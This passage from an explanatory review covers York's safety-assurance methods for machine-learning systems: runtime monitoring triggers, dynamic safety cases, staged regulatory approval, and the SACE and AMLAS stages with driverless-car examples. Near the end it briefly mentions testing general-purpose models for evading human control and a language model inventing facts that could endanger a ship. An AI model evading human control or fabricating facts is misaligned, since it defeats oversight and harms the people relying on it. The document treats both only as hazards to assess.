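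Using machine learning to check a system that relies on machine learning may also seem circular. The York researchers suggest using models that people can inspect, combining different methods and applying published criteria for sound machine learning. They also want engineers to write a separate argument for why the analysis should be trusted. These precautions are sensible, but the hospital study could not test them on a learned component. Jia acknowledges in the thesis that this part of the work had not "applied ML to ML".

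### Keeping the argument up to date

A *dynamic safety case* is a safety case that engineers or software update as evidence arrives during operation. Jia describes her work as an initial step, far from the full concept. Other researchers have since worked out in more detail what to measure and when to act.

SACE, York's guidance on safety cases for whole autonomous systems, excludes operation. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, also from York, propose a way to choose what to monitor. For each claim in the safety case, engineers ask what could happen in operation to undermine it, how they would find out, and what result should trigger a response. In their example of a driverless car, these are some of the triggers:

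| What engineers monitor | What triggers a response |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed per 1,000 miles across the fleet | More than 10% above the rate in testing |
| Camera images | Conditions outside those in the test images |
| Object detection software | A version that nobody has approved |
| Camera calibration | More than six months since the last one |

When a trigger occurs, engineers assess how it affects the safety case. They may find that the argument still holds, or they may restrict where the cars operate, reduce their speed or ground the fleet.

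This approach is easier to connect to the safety argument than a search for patterns, but it can reveal only problems that someone thought to monitor. Machine learning could in principle find others, though the beta-blocker study could not because the team chose all six variables based on its safety analysis and the clinical setting.

Risk can rise even while a system has no accidents. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) illustrates this with an invented example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A safeguard is meant to disengage the learned vision system when it is no longer reliable. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability was 0.75. To clear the runway faster, the operator then lets the aircraft drift further before the safeguard acts. By the original standard, the safeguard now fails in 4 of 10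 operations. Combining these results with the tests lowers its estimated reliability to (24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 0.71.

Denney and Pai also revised their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. Together, the changes raise the probability of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. If the operator also relaxes emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original figure and above the acceptable limit, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai acknowledge legitimate doubts about calculating probabilities for such rare events, but suggest that measuring the change in risk partly avoids the problem.

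A long record of good results can also make a recent deterioration hard to see. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, studied a detector that had found 2,334 traffic cones in testing and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. Ten further misses in a row would lower the overall rate only to 95.3%. Their method therefore raises confidence gradually while the detector stays within its limits and lowers confidence immediately when the detector goes outside them. They demonstrated it in simulated construction zones, where the position of every cone was known. On a real road, engineers would need another way to find out what the detector had missed.

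In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) come closer to using machine learning to revise the permitted conditions. They used simulation records of a self-parking car to learn limits on conditions such as lighting, fog and speed. One learned rule excludes speeds above 43.8 km/h in certain conditions, but another permits speeds above 56.6 km/h in the same conditions if the rain stays below a set level. It is hard to see why driving faster would make the car safer, so an engineer should investigate such rules before using them.

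However, reviewing every change by hand takes a lot of work. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, cite research that found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and error-prone. They propose a framework covering design, operation and later changes, but have so far implemented only the design stage. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that continuous data can overwhelm the people or software assessing it, and that no common standards exist for managing the evidence or revising the argument.

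### Approval in two phases

McDermid, Jia and Habli propose that regulators approve an autonomous system in two phases. The first approval would rely mainly on design-time evidence and allow only limited operation. The regulator would then widen the permission step by step if data from operation supported the safety case, or narrow it if they did not. The shuttle might begin on one route in dry weather at midday, and later run in rain or near sunset.

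Experience at midday is weak evidence of how the detector performs at sunset, so each extension needs new tests for the new conditions, as well as a good record in the old ones. As with the limits for testing, the regulator and the developer should agree beforehand what results would justify an extension or a restriction.

Suppose the shuttle's operator expands to a fleet, and in its first year the fleet injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same roads. A regulator using the two-phase approach could count this as evidence for allowing wider operation.

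Suppose several of the shuttles drive into closed-off roadworks, but nobody is hurt. The regulator could bar the fleet from routes with roadworks and let it keep operating elsewhere.

That restriction would follow visible incidents, whereas the York framework is meant to find such problems by searching operating data. This problem could not have shown up in the injury figures, because nobody was hurt. Those figures would also be of little use for estimating how often the rarest accidents happen. By the same arithmetic as for the test images, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a particular kind of accident to show, with 95% confidence, that that kind of accident happens less than once in 100 million miles.

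## What appears in York's later guidance

The 2019 paper gives little detail on how an engineer would carry out each step. McDermid, Jia and Habli expected much of that detail to come from the Body of Knowledge, guidance that the Assuring Autonomy International Programme was compiling. *Assuring Autonomy* (McDermid, 2020) presented the development of the Body of Knowledge under headings such as open environments, interaction between people and autonomous vehicles, and regulation. The University of York now keeps the collection as an archive of use cases and guidance for several domains.

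York's later guidance gives engineers an order of work. AMLAS, published in 2021, covers machine-learning components, and SACE, published in 2022, covers whole autonomous systems. Both divide the work into stages. At the end of each stage, engineers use the evidence they have just produced to fill in a template for part of the safety case.

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain AMLAS using the example of a driverless car that must obey stop signs. The hazard is that the car enters a junction without stopping. Engineers could use SACE to get from this hazard to a requirement on the component that detects signs, and AMLAS to get from that requirement to the component's training data.

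### From the junction to the sign detector

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages. In the first, engineers define what the car does for itself, its operational design domain and the situations it may meet there. A description that is too coarse can hide a hazard. For example, a description of an office robot's surroundings might list "walls" without mentioning the translucent ones, which certain sensors cannot detect.

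In stage two, engineers compare the real situation with the system's model of it for each decision the system makes. A car that fails to detect a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, and one that detects a sign where there is none may brake for no reason and be hit from behind.

Stage three produces a *safe operating concept*, which states how the whole car must behave to control these hazards. It can include tighter limits for when something fails. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue slowly to a safe place using its short-range ones. Engineers need to know how safe the car must be, but Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already settled this. They describe a UK Law Commission consultation that offered three ways of comparing automated cars with human drivers, none of which won majority support. Like the 2019 paper, SACE sets no safety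 threshold.

In stage four, engineers pass the requirements down through the levels of the design to the sign detector. In stage five, they justify the design. A second detector, for instance, helps only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. In stage six, they look for new ways the chosen design could cause harm. In one example, a passenger shuttle's cameras work poorly in strong, low sun, so it may drive too close to the footpath.

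Stage seven deals with a system that leaves its operational design domain, for example because sleet has turned to snow. Handing control to a person may not help. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, and at 60 mph a car covers more than 900 metres in that time. They also warn that people who rarely take control lose the skill, and usually have to take over in difficult conditions. The guidance covers handover more fully than the 2019 paper does. In stage eight, engineers verify the requirements through tests, simulation or mathematical proof.

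McDermid and colleagues describe two further methods that connect SACE with AMLAS: SAUS, for errors in the system's picture of the world, and SADA, for bad decisions.

### From the sign detector to its data and back

AMLAS has six stages:

| Stage | What engineers do | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the component must do for the system to be safe | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1%, and place signs to within 1.2 metres |
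| 2. Requirements | Turn this into measures that developers can test | Score at least 0.90 for mean average precision, across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage |
| 3. Data | Collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs not found on UK roads, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Training | Build a model and justify the choices made | Adapt an existing detector, then weigh missed signs against false ones when choosing between candidates |
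| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that its developers have not used | Add difficult images, such as half-hidden signs in fog and poor light, and find how much fog makes the detector fail |
| 6. Deployment | Check the model in the real system and plan how to monitor it | Repeat the tests after compressing the model to run on the car's computer |

As with the shuttle, the test results then support claims about the detector, which in turn support claims about the whole car. If the detector fails in moderate fog, engineers can collect more foggy images and retrain it, or return to SACE and keep the car off the road in fog.

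This requirement is much more specific than anything in the 2019 paper, and it shows how easily a requirement's meaning can change as it is turned into more detailed ones. At 30 mph, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 180 pictures in that time. Missing the sign in 5% of them means missing it in nine pictures, which is probably harmless. But if engineers calculate the 95% over all signs together, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still pass. The limit on false detections also leaves the rest of the car with many to handle, since 1% of frames could mean 18 false signs a minute.

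Mean average precision is even less directly related to the hazard. It combines missed signs, false detections and position errors in one score, calculated over a range of confidence settings. The car will use only one of those settings, so a score of 0.90 does not show how many signs it will miss. Paterson and colleagues therefore want developers to show that the score is strict enough to satisfy the original requirements. For position, they propose showing that any detection that fails the image-based measure also fails the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument depends on the converse, that any detection outside the limit fails the image-based measure. Otherwise a detector could pass while putting signs in the wrong place. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that defining precise measures for safety requirements remains an open problem.

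The data requirements are demanding too. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Developers must have samples of every combination that can occur. If all of them could, and each needed the 300 images required to support a miss rate below 1%, the total would be more than half a million images. Paterson and colleagues don't ask for that many images of each combination, so developers must explain why a much smaller sample is enough.

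Mathematical proof can fill part of this gap. In the fog example, a tool called DeepCert can prove that simulated fog below a certain level will not make the model misclassify any image in the verification set. However, the proof applies only to those images and to fog as the tool represents it, so road tests are still needed to check whether real fog has the same effect.

### How much of the 2019 framework survives

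Most of the design-time half of the framework has a counterpart in the guidance, though often in a different form:

| Idea in the 2019 paper | Status | In the later guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Start from hazards and trace them to learned components | Present | SACE covers the system, and AMLAS continues into the component |
| Compare the real world with the world as imagined | Changed | SACE separates all possible situations from those the engineers know about |
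| Look for ten kinds of gap | Changed | Similar concerns appear at different stages, but not as a single list |
| Give hazardous situations extra weight in the data | Changed | AMLAS calls for balanced development data and puts the extra weight on difficult cases in the verification data |
| Revise the safety case using data from operation | Changed | AMLAS includes monitoring and renewed hazard analysis, but SACE leaves operational work out |
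| Use machine learning to search operating data for unexpected causes | Absent | Neither method includes such a search |
| Approve limited operation first, then widen it | Absent | Neither method sets out a sequence of approvals |

SACE 1.1, issued in July 2026, still covers only work done before deployment. It makes some use of operating data, since engineers can compare their list of situations with records from systems already in service and design a monitor for gradual deterioration. But it gives no method to the people who manage safety during operation. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the top claim in the SACE template is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life". Evidence gathered before deployment cannot support that claim for long unless it is kept up to date.

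AMLAS goes further by having engineers plan two kinds of monitoring in its final stage. While the system runs, a monitor checks whether the component still meets its requirements. If the component does not, the system falls back on another component or mode. Over a longer period, people look for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable.

Paterson and colleagues give an example from an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, users could receive a correct positive result with too little of the suspicious tissue marked on the accompanying map. The original hazard analysis had not included this condition, so the team reassessed the hazards after discovering it. McDermid, Jia and Habli wanted operating experience to lead to such corrections, but Paterson and colleagues do not describe a machine-learning search like the one in the medication study. They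 list continuous assurance throughout a system's life as future work.

The evidence that the 2019 framework directly influenced AMLAS and SACE is weak. Jia and Habli helped write the AMLAS paper, and McDermid and Habli helped write SACE. Both methods came out of the programme that supported the framework, but neither the 2025 AMLAS paper nor SACE 1.1 cites the framework. Paterson and colleagues say AMLAS started from a survey by Rob Ashmore, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson of ways to assure each step of machine-learning development. Hawkins and colleagues draw on aerospace practice and on York's earlier templates for software safety arguments, and they cite the Body of Knowledge.

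Colleagues can pass on ideas without citing them, so the missing citations do not rule out influence. But most of the shared ideas, such as starting from hazards and passing requirements down to components, were standard in safety engineering before 2019. The later guidance lacks the search of operating data and the staged approval, which would have been better evidence of influence.

### Who answers for the remaining risk

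McDermid, Jia and Habli had remarked on a "responsibility gap" in the 2019 paper, and McDermid and Habli returned to it with Simon Burton, Tom Lawton, Phillip Morgan and Zoe Porter in *Mind the Gaps* (2020). The gaps in the later paper differ from the ten in the framework. A *semantic gap* arises when designers cannot fully specify what a system should do. A *responsibility gap* arises when the usual conditions for holding someone morally responsible for harm are not met, and a *liability gap* when the usual conditions for compensating the victim are not met.

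Suppose the driverless car misses a stop sign half covered in ivy and injures a cyclist. The passenger was not driving, and the engineers may have followed accepted practice without foreseeing an obscured sign. It may be hard to find anyone who both controlled what happened and understood the danger, but the cyclist still needs compensation.

Hawkins and colleagues cite *Mind the Gaps* in discussing how a requirement's intent can get lost between levels of a design. They also observe that the people exposed to a risk are often not the people who accept it. For an autonomous car, passengers and other road users bear the risk, while automotive engineers judge whether it is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues want the basis for that judgement documented and communicated. This would help an investigator establish who decided what, but it would not settle whether the decision was fair to the cyclist.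 SACE leaves legal and ethical questions to separate guidance. McDermid and colleagues describe another York process, SOCA, for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable, including in how it distributes benefits and harms.

### Use and evidence of benefit

AMLAS has had a range of users. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, industries across the world have adopted it, from healthcare to transport. Paterson and colleagues report that it has also supported guidance for defence, the National Health Service and the car industry. They describe three published applications in some detail:

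- Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe before they could write requirements for the model.
- Borg and colleagues built a safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system. They found the repeated passes through the stages important, and emphasised the need for context and clear safety requirements.
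- Hawkins and other researchers applied all six stages to a satellite system for detecting wildfires. Their argument dealt with two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one.

These cases show that teams in quite different fields can follow the method and produce a safety case. Borg's is particularly useful because Paterson and colleagues count it as an independent evaluation. The wildfire case is less independent because Murray Ireland of the space company Craft Prospect, whose endorsement appears on the Centre's page, co-wrote it. He describes the mission as simulated. Neither the Centre nor Paterson and colleagues compare accidents or injuries with and without AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating whether the method is feasible and produces clear safety cases.

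There is less evidence of how SACE works in practice. Its guidance illustrates the stages with systems such as an office robot, a car and an insulin pump, but these are teaching examples. Version 1.1, published four years after the first issue, still refers to planned case studies and invites readers to share their experience.

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), York researchers Habli, Rob Alexander and Richard Hawkins warned that safety-case methods in general lack evidence that they work. All three also co-wrote SACE, so the warning comes from people who develop such methods. Widespread use does not supply the missing evidence, since organisations may adopt a method because a regulator expects it or because nothing better is available.

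Accident rates would be the most convincing evidence, but a test like the comparison of hazard analyses at the fertiliser plant would be quicker. Two similar teams could assess the same sign detector, one with AMLAS and one with its usual process, and an independent group could count the known faults each team found. This would show whether the extra work reveals problems that engineers would otherwise miss, though not whether AMLAS prevents injuries.

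### Extending the approach to general-purpose AI

In 2025, McDermid, Jia and Habli returned to the relation between safety engineering and AI research in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They use *upstream* safety to mean work on a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it, such as testing whether it can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. *Downstream* safety concerns a system in its context of use, such as assessing a driverless car on particular roads.

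The authors suggest that safety engineers and AI researchers could use each other's knowledge. Safety engineers look for common causes that can defeat several safeguards at once, and the same idea could help researchers judge whether a model's protections are independent. Knowledge of a language model's weaknesses could inform the hazard analysis of an autonomous ship that relies on the model to plan voyages. For example, the model's tendency to invent facts would endanger the ship if it led to a route through shallow water. This continues the 2019 paper's treatment of AI researchers' "concrete problems" as possible causes of hazards.

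Habli, Hawkins, Paterson, Jia, McDermid and others propose a broader structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument considers safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and equity, connects the technical evidence to its social setting, and builds on established safety practice. Like the 2019 paper, it requires the whole system to be judged in context, but it also covers new hazards that may arise from the abilities of the most advanced models.

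AMLAS does not yet provide the component-level evidence that such an argument would need for a language model. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and they explicitly treat large language models as a separate case. Many different voyage plans may be acceptable, whereas there is only one correct answer to whether a picture contains a stop sign. The ship's developers also could not carry out the data stage as written if they bought the model from a company that does not disclose its training data. Paterson and colleagues plan to extend AMLAS to reinforcement learning and several other techniques, but they do not name language models among them.
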